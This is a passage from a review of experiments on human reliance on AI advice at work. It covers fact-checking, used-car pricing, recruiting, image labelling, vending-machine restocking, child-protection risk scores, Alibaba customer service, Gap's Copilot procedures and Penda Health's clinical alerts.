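| People decide everything and see one of three probability levels | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without its probability | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

The last row shows the arrangement that Agarwal and colleagues derived as the best. The AI decides alone when its probability is below 33% or above 69%, and people decide the cases in between, where they can see the probability. The result is statistically indistinguishable from the row above, because a probability close to 50% gives people little information. Almost all of the benefit comes from dividing the cases well between people and the AI, rather than from having both work on the same case. If a person must make every decision,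 showing the AI's probability helps a good deal, and showing it as one of three levels works as well as giving an exact number. But the result is still slightly worse than the AI alone.

The best arrangement beats the AI alone by only 1.6 points and takes 20 seconds of human work per statement. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious an error would be. The 33% and 69% boundaries are also specific to this model and these participants. A stronger model would give high-confidence answers more often, leaving fewer cases for people. The method also needs calibrated probabilities, so an employer would have to keep collecting cases with known answers, including some that the AI now decides without human review.

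People may also resist handing over decisions. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, asked 121 people which of three AI advisers they would use for various everyday tasks. Participants rejected all three 12% of the time when the adviser would only be consulted, and 38% when it would act on their behalf. The choices were hypothetical and about personal life, so they are weak evidence about work.

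### How the advice looks

An easier option is to keep the same division of labour but show people more about each piece of advice. Mishra and colleagues tested this with 240 people in Germany and Austria who had bought or evaluated used cars. Each person looked at photographs and technical specifications in 16 listings and decided whether the asking price was reasonable or too high. Three car experts had established the right answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave the advice, and the researchers chose listings so that it was right exactly 75% of the time.

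One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. A second group also saw two separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the specifications. A third saw the overall verdict with a short explanation, and the fourth saw all three verdicts, each with an explanation.

| Display | Under-reliance | Over-reliance | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 32% | 56% | 61.8% |
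| With separate verdicts | 28% | 64% | 63.1% |
| With an explanation | 28% | 60% | 63.9% |
| With both | 23% | 65% | 66.9% |

Accuracy rises from the first row to the last because people in the last group were more willing to agree with the advice. Richer displays made almost no difference to how well people could tell right advice from wrong. The last group followed right advice 77% of the time and wrong advice 65% of the time, a gap of about 13 points, compared with about 12 points for the plainest display.

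Such a display can appear to help if the AI is right often enough. From the first row to the last, acceptance rose by 9.6 percentage points for right advice and 8.4 points for wrong advice. At those rates, the richest display would raise joint accuracy for any AI that is right more than 47% of the time. Nearly every AI that a company would consider buying is right more often than that, so this is the kind of misleading gain in accuracy that Schoeffer and colleagues warned about.

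All four groups would have done better by always following the AI, which was right 75% of the time. More than two thirds of their overrides rejected correct advice. The over-reliance figures should be read with caution, because someone tossing a coin in a yes-or-no task would accept half of the wrong advice, and 56% is not far above that. The study also paid participants £2.50 however well they did, which gave them little reason to think hard about difficult listings.

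The separate verdicts changed people's decisions only when the verdicts agreed, which participants took as a sign that the AI was right. Neither agreement nor disagreement was informative, because the researchers had fixed the AI's accuracy at 75% in both cases. This design shows that agreement is persuasive in itself, but it is a little unfair to the participants, because outside the experiment two assessments based on different evidence usually deserve more confidence when they agree.

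The results for explanations fit with earlier research. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance but explanations added nothing beyond the prediction. In other experiments, explanations made people accept more advice without making them better at telling good advice from bad, and sometimes increased over-reliance. In one exception that may be useful for design, people relied less specifically on wrong outputs when the explanation contained inconsistencies. In other work, reliance depended more on whether a person could verify a claim independently than on whether it came with an explanation. The effort account would predict this, since an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking easier, and many explanations just give people more to read.

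### Withholding advice, or delaying it

An AI can also withhold advice on some decisions. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or a retirement plan. Each decision had four or five options, two of them good. About half of the participants received AI advice every time. The others were told that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and it displayed "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. The researchers then counted how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, when everyone received advice.

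The effect depended on how people rated their own financial skills. Among the 115 participants who rated themselves highest, the AI that sometimes abstained raised acceptance from 38.2% to 53.3%. Among the other 340, acceptance fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, which could be chance. The difference between the two groups' responses was statistically significant. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute it to mental burden. They suggest that people who trust their own judgment find it tiring to reconcile it with a stream of recommendations, and are more receptive when they get fewer.

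Two features of the design make that explanation less certain. On the two decisions where the other group got no advice, the AI recommended the alternative good option to the people who always got advice, whatever they had picked. Those who had already chosen well were advised to switch for no clear benefit, and may have learned to ignore the AI. The AI also withheld advice at random, although the instructions described its silence as deliberate. An employer would want to know whether the effect comes from fewer interruptions, less annoying advice, or the promise that the AI gives advice only when it has something to add.

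The AI's advice was always correct, so the experiment cannot show whether abstention also makes people accept more wrong advice. Rejecting the advice was not always a mistake either, because a person who kept the other good option lost nothing. The narrower practical lesson is that an abstaining AI may help with experienced staff who ignore a tool, but may do nothing for beginners who depend on it.

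Instead of withholding advice, a designer can delay it until the worker has committed to an answer. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that it is harder to accept advice without thinking. According to Mishra and colleagues' summary of earlier evidence, cognitive forcing reduces over-reliance but demands more effort. However, everyone in Wolczynski and colleagues' experiment answered before seeing advice, and most of those outside the top group still switched when the AI recommended something else.

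The fact-checking experiment gives some idea of how much an employer could gain by combining people's first answers with the AI's. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that a formula combining each person's stated probability with the AI's in the best possible way would be 75.3% accurate, compared with 74.9% for giving people only the uncertain cases. Those people had already seen the AI's probability when they stated their own, so their answers were not true first answers. But at least in that task, asking for a human judgment on every statement would take a lot of time and add very little accuracy.

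### Speed

Employers often introduce AI to save time, but workers can take a while to decide whether to accept its advice. The effort models assume that accepting advice takes no time or effort. In *Algorithm Reliance*, Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026) measured whether people followed an algorithm's advice and how quickly they decided.

Roughly 400 people took part in Snyder and colleagues' experiment, according to the University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?*. They served a queue of simulated customers, each of whom wanted a joke. For each customer, they saw ratings of four jokes and chose which of eight others that customer would like best. They worked for five rounds of five minutes, and their pay depended on how much each customer liked the joke and how long the customer had waited. The researchers varied whether participants had a good algorithm, a poor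 one or none, and how busy the queue was. In the busy version, according to the experiment's instructions, a new customer arrived every eight seconds on average. Participants with an algorithm could select its suggestion with one click.

People followed the advice more often when the algorithm was good and when the queue was busy. But they served customers faster than people without an algorithm only when both were true, even though working faster would have paid better in every version. In the other versions, they apparently used the time they could have saved to deliberate about the advice. In the busy version with the good algorithm, people became especially quick in the later rounds, as they increasingly defaulted to its suggestion.

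So an employer may not get the time savings until workers stop thinking much about each suggestion, which is also when they are least likely to notice a bad one. That was worthwhile in this study because the algorithm was good and a wrong suggestion meant only a poor joke. People with the poor algorithm made slightly worse recommendations than people with none. Time pressure made people follow advice more, but relying on that would be risky where errors are serious. The study supports Keppler's recommendation that managers decide whether they want an algorithm for speed or for accuracy before they introduce it.

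### What managers think of workers who use AI

The participants in these experiments had no boss, but in Weitzner's theory, workers override a good algorithm because agreeing with it makes them look weak. In six studies published in *The Leadership Quarterly* in 2026, Meyers, Briker and Bigman examined whether managers do think less of people who use AI. According to *Using Artificial Intelligence at Work Harms Managers' Trust* (Blizovsky, 2026), five were economic games in which participants acting as managers could win or lose real money by trusting someone. The first two had 392 and 601 participants. The sixth was a field study of academic supervisors who assessed real work by graduate students.

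In one experiment, managers trusted an employee's report 68% of the time if the employee had worked without AI and 24% if the employee had used it. Tangermann (2026) explains in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* that the managers knew whether the employee had used AI but were not judging the quality of the report. That probably makes the gap larger than it would be in an office, where a manager can usually read the report.

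Permission from the employer to use AI did not remove the penalty. Blizovsky reports that when the organisation explicitly encouraged AI use, the penalty shrank and was no longer statistically significant, though it may not have disappeared. Tangermann writes that workers are penalised even where employers encourage AI, which is hard to reconcile with that result. The smaller penalty is consistent with a suggestion from researchers writing in The Conversation (2025). They had found that people lose trust by disclosing their use of AI, and suggested that a workplace where AI use is normal and accepted could soften the effect.

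This supports an assumption behind the reputation account, though not the whole theory. In Weitzner's model, managers draw sensible conclusions about skill from forecasts and outcomes, whereas in these experiments they marked people down for using AI at all. A worker who expects that could ignore good advice, or take it and keep quiet. An acceptance log would show the first response, but the second could push AI use into unapproved tools that leave no log. The experiments measured how managers reacted, but not how workers would respond.

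### What short tasks with planted errors leave out

Experimenters choose how often the AI is wrong, and this choice affects the result. In the used-car study, the AI was wrong a quarter of the time, which is often enough for participants to stay wary. The coding study had one planted command per session. Since people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, the over-reliance rate from one study can't be applied to a tool with a different error rate. Planted errors also tend to be clear-cut, because researchers need to be certain they are errors. A reviewer at work, by contrast, may face a command that is dangerous only on one server.

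The sessions were also short. The abstention experiment took about 15 minutes, and the first stage of the fact-checking experiment took the median participant 44 minutes. Testers' attention to permission prompts fell by more than two thirds within one session, but this does not show whether it would recover overnight or keep falling over months of daily use. Feedback was artificial too. Most workers learn about only some of their mistakes, late, and often only the ones someone complained about, whereas the fact-checkers learned the right answer after every statement and the people making financial decisions never did.

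It is almost impossible to observe people working around AI in experiments like these. The used-car study, for example, made participants look at each listing for at least 20 seconds before moving on. Participants in an online study also have no backlog or impossible deadline, so they lack the obstacle that, in Alter's theory, starts a workaround.

Most of the participants were lay people doing an unfamiliar task. The fact-checkers overrated their own evidence, while the radiologists underrated the AI's. This suggests that professionals can make the same errors for different reasons, and that a remedy that works for one group could fail for the other.

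## Field experiments with working professionals

In a field experiment, people do paid work in their own occupation while a researcher randomises the AI they use or the workflow around it. The participants know the job, and doing it well can earn them money or more work. They may also have private information, meaning anything they know or notice about a case that the AI does not take into account. A worker who has no private information and is less accurate than the AI will usually make decisions worse by overriding it. If workers do have private information, their employer needs a way to use it without allowing too many mistaken overrides.

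### More accurate AI and less careful recruiters

To test his model of effort, Dell’Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters for an hour each in an experiment he reported in 2022. They charged about $40 on average and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each judged 44 applications for a software engineering job, deciding whom to interview on mathematical ability alone. He had built the applications from an international survey that measured adults' mathematical skill, so he knew the right answers. One group worked without AI. The others had an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of the time, and the instructions told them which. The first twelve applications were practice, with feedback. The results come from the other 32, after adjusting for differences between recruiters:

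| AI | Followed the AI | Correct decisions | Ten-point score | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20 |
| About 75% accurate | 53% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30 |
| About 85% accurate | 74% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 19 |
| Almost perfect | 85% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 19 |

Recruiters with the 75%-accurate AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85%-accurate AI. They also made slightly more correct decisions, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about half the time (p = 0.52). The gap is clearer on the ten-point score (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls), which rewards confidence in right decisions and penalises confidence in wrong ones. So the evidence that the better AI led to worse decisions comes much more from how confident recruiters were than from whom they would have interviewed.

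Dell’Acqua concludes that employers may sometimes get better results from a lower-quality AI. That is hard to accept here, because the 85% AI working alone would have beaten both groups by about ten points. The published averages allow a rough estimate of where those points went. For every 100 applications judged with the 85% AI, let *x* be the number of right recommendations that recruiters followed, and *y* the number of wrong ones:

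*x* + *y* = 73.9 (recommendations followed)

*x* + (15 − *y*) = 74.4 (correct decisions)

This gives *x* ≈ 67 and *y* ≈ 7, so the recruiters rejected about 18 of the 85 right recommendations and about 8 of the 15 wrong ones. Most of their errors came from rejecting right advice, whereas the phrase "falling asleep at the wheel" suggests accepting wrong advice.

By the same calculation, recruiters with the 75% AI rejected 23 of 75 right recommendations and accepted only about 1 of 25 wrong ones. It is hard to believe that they told right from wrong advice so well, so the averages may not fit together exactly. If the averages are roughly right, the better AI did lead recruiters to accept more wrong advice, as the effort account predicts, but they still overrode it far too often. Even recruiters with the almost perfect AI overrode it about 15% of the time, and nearly all of those overrides were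 mistakes.

The recruiters probably had little private information, since the applications and the two imperfect algorithms came from the same survey data. Experience did not help them recognise this. The almost perfect AI raised accuracy by 10.9 points for experienced recruiters and 16.8 points for the others, while the 75% accurate AI raised it by 3.1 and 0.4 points respectively. The experienced recruiters seem to have kept using their own judgment in both cases, although the groups are small and these differences are uncertain.

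### Reliance that an evaluator can see

The experiments on managers' trust did not show how workers would respond if they expected a penalty for using AI. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) tested this with 450 freelancers hired through Upwork, an online labour market. Each labelled 50 blurred images, choosing from 16 categories such as bear, dog and truck. For each image, they gave an answer, saw the AI's, and could then switch. They read in the instructions that the AI was right 85% of the time.

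The job paid $10, and 30% of the workers would be invited back at double the pay, based partly on scores from a human resources specialist. The specialist saw every worker's final accuracy and, for two-thirds of them, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what information the specialist would see, and that the specialist had to judge who would be most accurate if they repeated the task with the same kind of help.

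| | Reliance hidden | Reliance visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched, when the AI disagreed | 64% | 56% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers who matched or beat the AI's 85% | 24.7% | 18.5% |

The drop in switching fits the reputation account better than the effort account. Workers whose reliance was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers weren't significantly more accurate. They also got no better at choosing when to switch.

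Almog then simulated overriding a random 14% of the switches made by workers whose reliance was not visible. This cut their gain from the AI from 23.8 points to 20.4, almost the same as the gain for workers whose reliance was visible (20.3). Being watched therefore had about the same effect as rejecting advice at random. Most of the advice was right, so the loss came mainly from rejecting correct advice.

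Almog's model shows how a small penalty can do this. Suppose a worker is 60% sure that an image shows a bear, and the AI labels it a dog. Someone who cares only about accuracy should switch whenever

own confidence < AI accuracy

which holds here, because 60% is less than 85%. If the evaluator penalises each switch, the condition becomes

own confidence < AI accuracy − penalty

To measure the penalty, Almog asked returning workers to score 20 real profiles of other workers. They would earn money for correct answers by a worker they were paired with, and were more likely to be paired with someone they had scored highly. One more percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by 1 point, while one more percentage point of switching lowered it by 0.36. Against evaluators like these, a worker should switch only when less than 49% sure, so this one would keep "bear". (The model assumes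 that the AI is still right 85% of the time when the worker disagrees with it, which is too generous to the AI.)

So the workers who feared a penalty also imposed one. The penalty would make sense only if workers who switched often later did worse than their accuracy suggested. It seems to be for appearing to lack confidence more than for appearing lazy. When Almog let workers choose a trait to highlight in public feedback, 12% chose confidence in their own judgment if the feedback would not mention their AI use, and 26% did if it might.

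Almog tried to reassure half of the workers whose reliance was visible by telling them that the specialist already knew about their strong record on the platform, but they switched no more often than the other half. Some said this raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using less AI.

The workers had some information the AI lacked, because it sometimes failed on images that are easy for people. But the AI was still more accurate than any of them working alone, and making reliance visible did not help them use that information. In a job like this, an employer could show evaluators the final accuracy and hide the switching rate. That is harder where nobody knows the right answers, because the acceptance log may be the only measure a manager has.

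### Limited overrides and workers' forecasts

The usual reason for letting workers override an algorithm is that they might have information it lacks. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, give this reason when introducing their experiment at a car-parts retailer, where merchants could override a data-driven tool. But the same permission also lets workers override the algorithm out of habit or on a hunch.

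In *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) tested a cap on overrides with 553 workers at a Chinese company that runs more than 59,000 smart vending machines. An AI decided how much of each product to restock. The researchers randomly assigned workers to one of three rules: no overrides, unlimited overrides, or at most two reductions per machine. Unlimited overrides cut inventory by 1.95% but also cut sales by 1.19%, which suggests that workers were removing stock that would have sold. With the cap, workers chose better products to override, and inventory fell by 1.28% without hurting sales.

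An invented example shows why a cap can help. A worker is considering overriding six yes-or-no decisions, with a 90%, 75%, 55%, 45%, 35% and 30% chance of being right. Making all six overrides would give 3.3 right and 2.7 wrong on average, a net gain of 0.6 correct decisions. If a cap limited the worker to two and they chose the best two, the average gain would be 1.65 − 0.35 = 1.3. A worker who knew the exact chances would make the first three overrides and gain 1.4 on average, so the cap would slightly harm them. It helps people who rank their doubts correctly but think too many of them are justified, as the overconfident fact-checkers might.

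Zhao and colleagues found the largest gains among experienced workers and for products whose sales were still growing, where local knowledge may add most to past sales data. Unlimited overrides caused losses because workers rejected correct advice. The cap reduced those losses while still letting workers use some of their private information. But a worker who has used both overrides can't correct a third error. This limit may be acceptable for drinks and snacks but would be a poor rule for drug doses.

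Workers can also contribute what they know before the algorithm gives its advice. In *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* (2021), Kawaguchi tested this in an experiment at a company that runs drinks vending machines in Japan. The algorithm advised workers on which products to stock and updated its estimates each week with new sales data. In one version, it started from the workers' own forecasts of how new products would sell.

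The algorithm had raised revenue in simulations but did not in the field, because workers on average ignored it, according to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2023). Workers mainly blamed the extra work of following it, according to a shorter HKUST account. Unlike in the effort models, the easy option here was to ignore the advice and leave the machine as it was. High performers were more likely than others to ignore the advice. When the algorithm included workers' forecasts, some workers followed it, and high performers were then more likely than others to do so.

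If the simulations were right, the workers were mostly rejecting good advice. It is less clear whether including their forecasts fixed this. An algorithm that starts from a worker's forecast will give advice closer to what the worker already intended, so workers can follow it more often without changing their minds. The forecasts could also have improved the advice, but we can't tell which of these happened just because workers followed the advice more often.

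New powers can also take time to have an effect. In *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing*, a pharmacy chain gave local managers authority over prices. The managers didn't start using it for two months, and then tended to raise the prices of expensive drugs. A six-week trial would have shown no effect.

### Risk scores in child protection

Private information mattered much more in an experiment by Grimon and Mills (2026), whose paper is also called *Better Together* but is unrelated to the hiring study mentioned earlier. The experiment ran from November 2020 to March 2022 in a Colorado county where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning. They have a few minutes to decide whether to investigate each report of possible child abuse or neglect, and they investigate about 30%.

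The county introduced an algorithm that scores each child from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal to foster care within two years. A score of 1 means a risk below 0.5%, 15 means 14%, and 20 means 48%. Given one child who is later removed and one who isn't, the algorithm ranks the removed child higher about 76% of the time. It relies mostly on the family's history with child protection services. It does not use the current allegation, so the workers always have important information that the algorithm lacks.

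The meeting's design made use of this by having a worker read out the full allegation before someone, usually the supervisor, looked up the score. The team then talked until everyone agreed on a decision. Training had included examples in which the score should not decide the case. A clear allegation of sexual abuse requires an investigation even if the family has no history, and a high score can't justify an investigation if the allegation doesn't meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect.

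For 17 months, the tool showed scores for a randomly chosen set of families and hid them for the rest. The experiment covered 4,681 children. Teams did not have to consult the tool, but they wrote down the scores in at least 73% of the cases where scores were available. Children in families with visible scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions involving injuries. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The evidence is good but not overwhelming, because the researchers had registered the six measures in advance but not the way of combining them.

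These gains did not come from following the score, since the teams investigated no more families overall and no more children with high scores. They did investigate more of the children who turned out to be in danger and fewer of those who were not. A manager who looked only at how often decisions matched the score might have concluded that the tool had failed. Grimon and Mills suggest that it saved workers from having to piece together a family's history, which left them more time to consider the new allegation in light of that history. The teams' notes support this explanation, as workers seem to have paid more attention to family structure and recent changes in circumstances when scores were available. The gains were concentrated in complex cases.

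Over-reliance and under-reliance are hard to define here, because a risk score does not recommend a decision. A high score might be accurate even if an investigation would do the child no good. Grimon and Mills estimate that letting the algorithm decide alone, which the law and practical constraints ruled out, would have produced worse results than the teams achieved using it. They also estimate that requiring an investigation above a certain score would not have helped. This implies that the teams were not making many mistakes when they chose not to investigate high-scoring cases, though it rests on statistical estimates rather than a randomised comparison.

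A second experiment found a similar result, but for a different reason. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, randomised access to risk scores for 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. This time, supervisors who saw the scores acted on them. Children at the highest predicted risk received more foster-care placements and services, while little changed for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell. Reports are a weaker measure than hospital visits because they depend on someone noticing and calling. Neither experiment found that scores widened racial disparities, although only 3.6% of the children in the Colorado study were recorded as Black.

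### Suggested replies in customer service

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment at Taobao, the shopping platform of the Chinese company Alibaba. For four weeks in early 2024, Alibaba gave a generative AI assistant to a random half of 5,940 customer service agents who had been in the job for less than a year. The assistant used language models from 2023, which are much weaker than current ones. When a customer asked about a refund or a late parcel, the assistant suggested a diagnosis and a solution. The agent could accept the suggestion by sending it with one click, edit it first or ignore it.

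Customer-service agents at Alibaba used the AI assistant in 21.5% of chats, and in most of those they sent a suggestion unedited. About 18% of agents never used it. Access to the assistant cut the time needed to identify a customer's problem by 7.9% and total chat time by 1.1%. Customer ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. But the share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days stayed at about 38%, which ratings alone would not have shown. The assistant could help an agent explain a refund, but it couldn't authorise one that Alibaba's rules did not allow.

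The assistant's effects continued after the stage in which it made suggestions. Ni and colleagues divided each chat into three stages: identifying the problem and proposing a solution, resolving the problem, and confirming that the customer was satisfied. They estimate that using the assistant made agents reply 7.7% faster in the final stage, where they had no AI help. Over the whole chat, customers wrote shorter messages, sent about one fewer picture in every ten chats, and gave more brief replies such as "yes". A customer who only confirms what the agent says shares less of what only the customer knows, so the agent may be less likely to notice a wrong diagnosis. However, repeat contacts did not rise on average, so there is no sign that agents often missed wrong diagnoses for this reason.

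The researchers also compared the problem the assistant had diagnosed with the one the agent recorded at the end of the chat. The agents with the lowest previous ratings used 40.4% of suggestions when the two matched and 37.0% when they did not. The agents with the highest ratings used 19.7% and 15.5%. Ni and colleagues call this selective use, but a gap of three or four points suggests that agents could barely tell good suggestions from bad ones. The measure is rough, because an agent's record may copy the assistant's diagnosis. An unused suggestion is also not always a case of under-reliance, since an agent can ignore a good suggestion and type the same thing.

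The averages combine very different effects on different agents. Access to the assistant raised the ratings of the lowest-rated fifth by 0.81 points and lowered those of the highest-rated fifth by 0.28. Among the highest-rated agents, three-day repeat contacts also rose by 0.9 percentage points. Ni and colleagues doubt that these agents were following bad advice, because they used the assistant least. They suggest that it disrupted how the agents handled several chats at once. Using it increased the time these agents spent away from a given chat by an estimated 27% (though this could be chance) and made their replies 9% slower. If that explanation is right, the loss came from a change in how they divided their attention, not from over-reliance or under-reliance.

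Some of the difference in ratings may also be a statistical artefact. Luck affects each month's ratings, so agents with very low ratings in one month will tend to do better in the next, and agents with very high ratings worse. A comparison with similar agents who lacked the assistant should remove this effect. But the average rating of the lowest-rated agents with the assistant rose by 0.80 points, from 2.18 to 2.98, and the estimated effect of access is 0.81. The estimate accounts for the whole rise, although luck alone would have produced some of it. Both the gain at the bottom and the loss at the top may therefore be overstated. The rise in repeat contacts is less affected by this problem, because the researchers did not sort agents by repeat contacts.

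### Required ways of working with AI

An employer could also tell people exactly how to work with an AI tool. Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, tested a required procedure with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap Inc. The researchers work at Microsoft, which makes Copilot, the AI assistant in the study. In the first task, the employees worked in pairs and had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for using AI in their part of the company. Half the pairs could use Copilot however they liked. The others had to discuss the plan in a video call and have Copilot write a first draft from the transcript.

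The required procedure did badly. Only 71 of its 97 pairs produced a document, compared with 93 of the 97 pairs who chose their own method. The documents they did produce scored 10.7 out of 22 on average, against 15.6 for the others. Many pairs had not followed the procedure, as the adjusted scores for pairs who submitted a document and described their work show:

| How the pair worked | Pairs | Score out of 22 |
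|---|---|---|
| Chose their own method | 84 | 17.2 |
| Followed the required procedure | 22 | 12.5 |
| Could not meet online | 23 | 12.3 |
| Met, but used Copilot separately | 17 | 9.8 |

Just over a third of the pairs told to follow the procedure did so, even though the session lasted only half an hour and researchers were running it. The pairs who met but used Copilot separately were working around the procedure, perhaps because it made it harder to finish. The pairs who couldn't connect had no official process to follow. But pairs who followed the procedure still scored nearly five points lower than pairs who chose their own method, so technical problems are unlikely to fully explain the procedure group's lower scores.

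The loss may have arisen because the employees knew details that Copilot did not. Each item in the plan had to name something specific, such as a system, a dataset or a figure. Under the procedure, Copilot's first draft could use only what the pair had thought to say aloud, whereas pairs who chose their own method could put what they knew straight into the document. The researchers did not record which of Copilot's suggestions were right, so the loss can't be divided into over-reliance and under-reliance. Much of it seems to come from the difficulty of coordinating two people and a machine in very little time.

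The size of the loss is uncertain for two reasons. First, all the pairs who chose their own method worked in the morning, and all the others worked in the afternoon. Farach and colleagues calculate that tiredness could explain the whole gap only if its effect were about three times the largest found in research on time of day. Second, the grader was an AI model that gave longer documents higher scores, and the morning pairs wrote more. Adjusting for length reduces the gap from 5.0 points to 3.3.

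The same employees then took part in a test of reframing, which means changing how people think about a tool without changing the tool or the rules. The morning group had ordinary training in Copilot's features. The afternoon group learned to treat Copilot as a "thought partner" by giving it context and going back and forth with it. Each person then wrote a response to three concerns about AI at the company.

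The afternoon group, which had the thought-partner training, scored 18.1 out of 20 and the morning group 17.3, a difference that could be chance. Two thirds of all the documents got full marks, which made any improvement hard to detect. Full marks were more common in the afternoon group (77% against 62%), but the researchers chose this comparison after seeing the scores. Only 87 of the 194 people in the afternoon group submitted a document, compared with 123 of 194 in the morning, so the higher share of full marks could be because weaker writers had given up or gone home. The afternoon group also became more willing to experiment with AI, but they started from a lower point and may just have been recovering from the frustrating first task.

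## Clinical trials of alerts and case routing

The child protection experiment in Colorado measured the effect of risk scores on children's hospital visits. Medical researchers have run similar trials of alerts that interrupt a clinician during a patient's visit, and of a score used to decide how many specialists look at a case.

### From a button to a background check

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda built an alert system called AI Consult.

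In the first version, from February 2024, a clinician clicked a button in the patient's electronic record, chose what to have reviewed, and got feedback from a language model. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. The feedback seems to have been good. When Penda audited 100 cases, its staff rated 85 of the outputs 4 or 5 out of 5 and found none unsafe. But clinicians often failed to act on correct feedback. A tool that works only on request also can't help a clinician who is wrong but confident, because that person has no reason to click.

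The second version, from January 2025, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the record automatically whenever a clinician finished a field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, and moved on. A green tick meant no concerns. A yellow bell meant a moderate concern, which the clinician could open or ignore. A red pop-up meant a possible danger to the patient. The clinician had to acknowledge it before continuing, but could then change the plan or leave it alone.

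Penda first ran the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had usually explained the plan, and changing it in front of the patient was awkward. Checking each field as the clinician left it solved this but could create a loop. If a red alert appeared while the clinician was typing in the next field, acknowledging it counted as leaving that field, so the model checked the half-written notes and could produce another red alert. Engineers found this loop in testing and stopped acknowledgements from triggering a check.

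Penda set the threshold for each colour by giving examples in the model's written instructions. Missing vital signs called for a red alert, because a clinician can't choose tests or diagnose properly without them. Gaps in the medical history also set off many red alerts at first. Korom and colleagues thought these alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have meant changing too much about how Penda's clinicians take histories, so Penda made that threshold more lenient. It also stopped the model from asking for tests that its clinics didn't offer.

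Before Penda added the green tick, clinicians waited in case a warning was coming. When many clinicians used the tool at once, responses often came too late to be useful, and engineers had to bring the average response time back under three seconds. Even after these changes, the tool produced about seven or eight outputs per visit, most of which did not interrupt anyone.

### Alerts left in red

Penda's main measure of whether clinicians acted on alerts was the share of visits "left in red", where the model's last check of at least one part of the record was still red. The tool ran silently for clinicians without access, so Penda could see how often they would have left a red alert unresolved.

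At the start, the rate was 35–40% in both groups. Clinicians who saw the pop-ups resolved hardly more of the problems than clinicians who never saw them. This was partly because red alerts didn't always display in the early weeks. But Penda reviewed the alerts, found them mostly good, and concluded that clinicians were often ignoring them.

In March 2025 Penda began what Korom and colleagues call active deployment. Respected clinicians at each clinic showed colleagues how they used the tool, and training sessions covered real cases in which someone had acted on a red alert. Managers tracked each clinician's left-in-red rate, told them how they ranked against their peers, and coached those who did badly. Some clinicians had been writing up visits afterwards, when the patient might already have collected the medicines. Penda coached them to write during the visit, so that an alert could still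 change the patient's care.

The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. Clinicians with the tool also started making fewer of the mistakes that set off alerts. The share of their visits in which the first check of any part was red fell from 45% to 35%, while the other group's stayed at 45–50%. The clinicians who ignored the most alerts did not improve in the same way, and their rate rose again towards the end.

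The evidence that the coaching reduced treatment errors is fairly weak, partly because the coaching was not randomised. The reduction in errors was 4% in the first month and 13% afterwards, but the margins of error overlap. During that first month, Penda had also fixed the tool's speed and adjusted its thresholds, and clinicians had become used to it.

In Almog's experiment, freelancers used AI less when an evaluator could see how much they relied on it. Penda also made reliance visible, but it praised clinicians for it. Clinicians under pressure to improve their ranking might follow wrong alerts, because the left-in-red rate grades them by the AI's judgment and counts rejecting a wrong alert the same as ignoring a correct one. Independent physicians found a treatment error in 68% of visits left in red for treatment, so in roughly a third the clinician may have been right. One clinician complained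 that the tool kept flagging injections even when the notes explained that the patient was vomiting everything.

Physicians found treatment errors in 34% of the visits where the final check of treatment was green, half the rate for red. Green therefore indicated a lower risk of error, but a clinician who took it to mean "no errors" would often have been wrong.

### Fewer errors, but no clear change in patients' health

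Two studies tested the second version of AI Consult, and they can look contradictory:

| | 2025 study | 2026 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 39,849 visits, 106 clinicians | 9,691 patients, 103 clinicians |
| Encouragement to use the tool | Coaching, peer champions, rankings | No added incentives |
| Main outcome | Errors found by physicians reading records | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Result with the tool | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors | No significant difference |
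| Median visit, with and without the tool | 16.4 and 13.0 minutes | 11 minutes in both groups |

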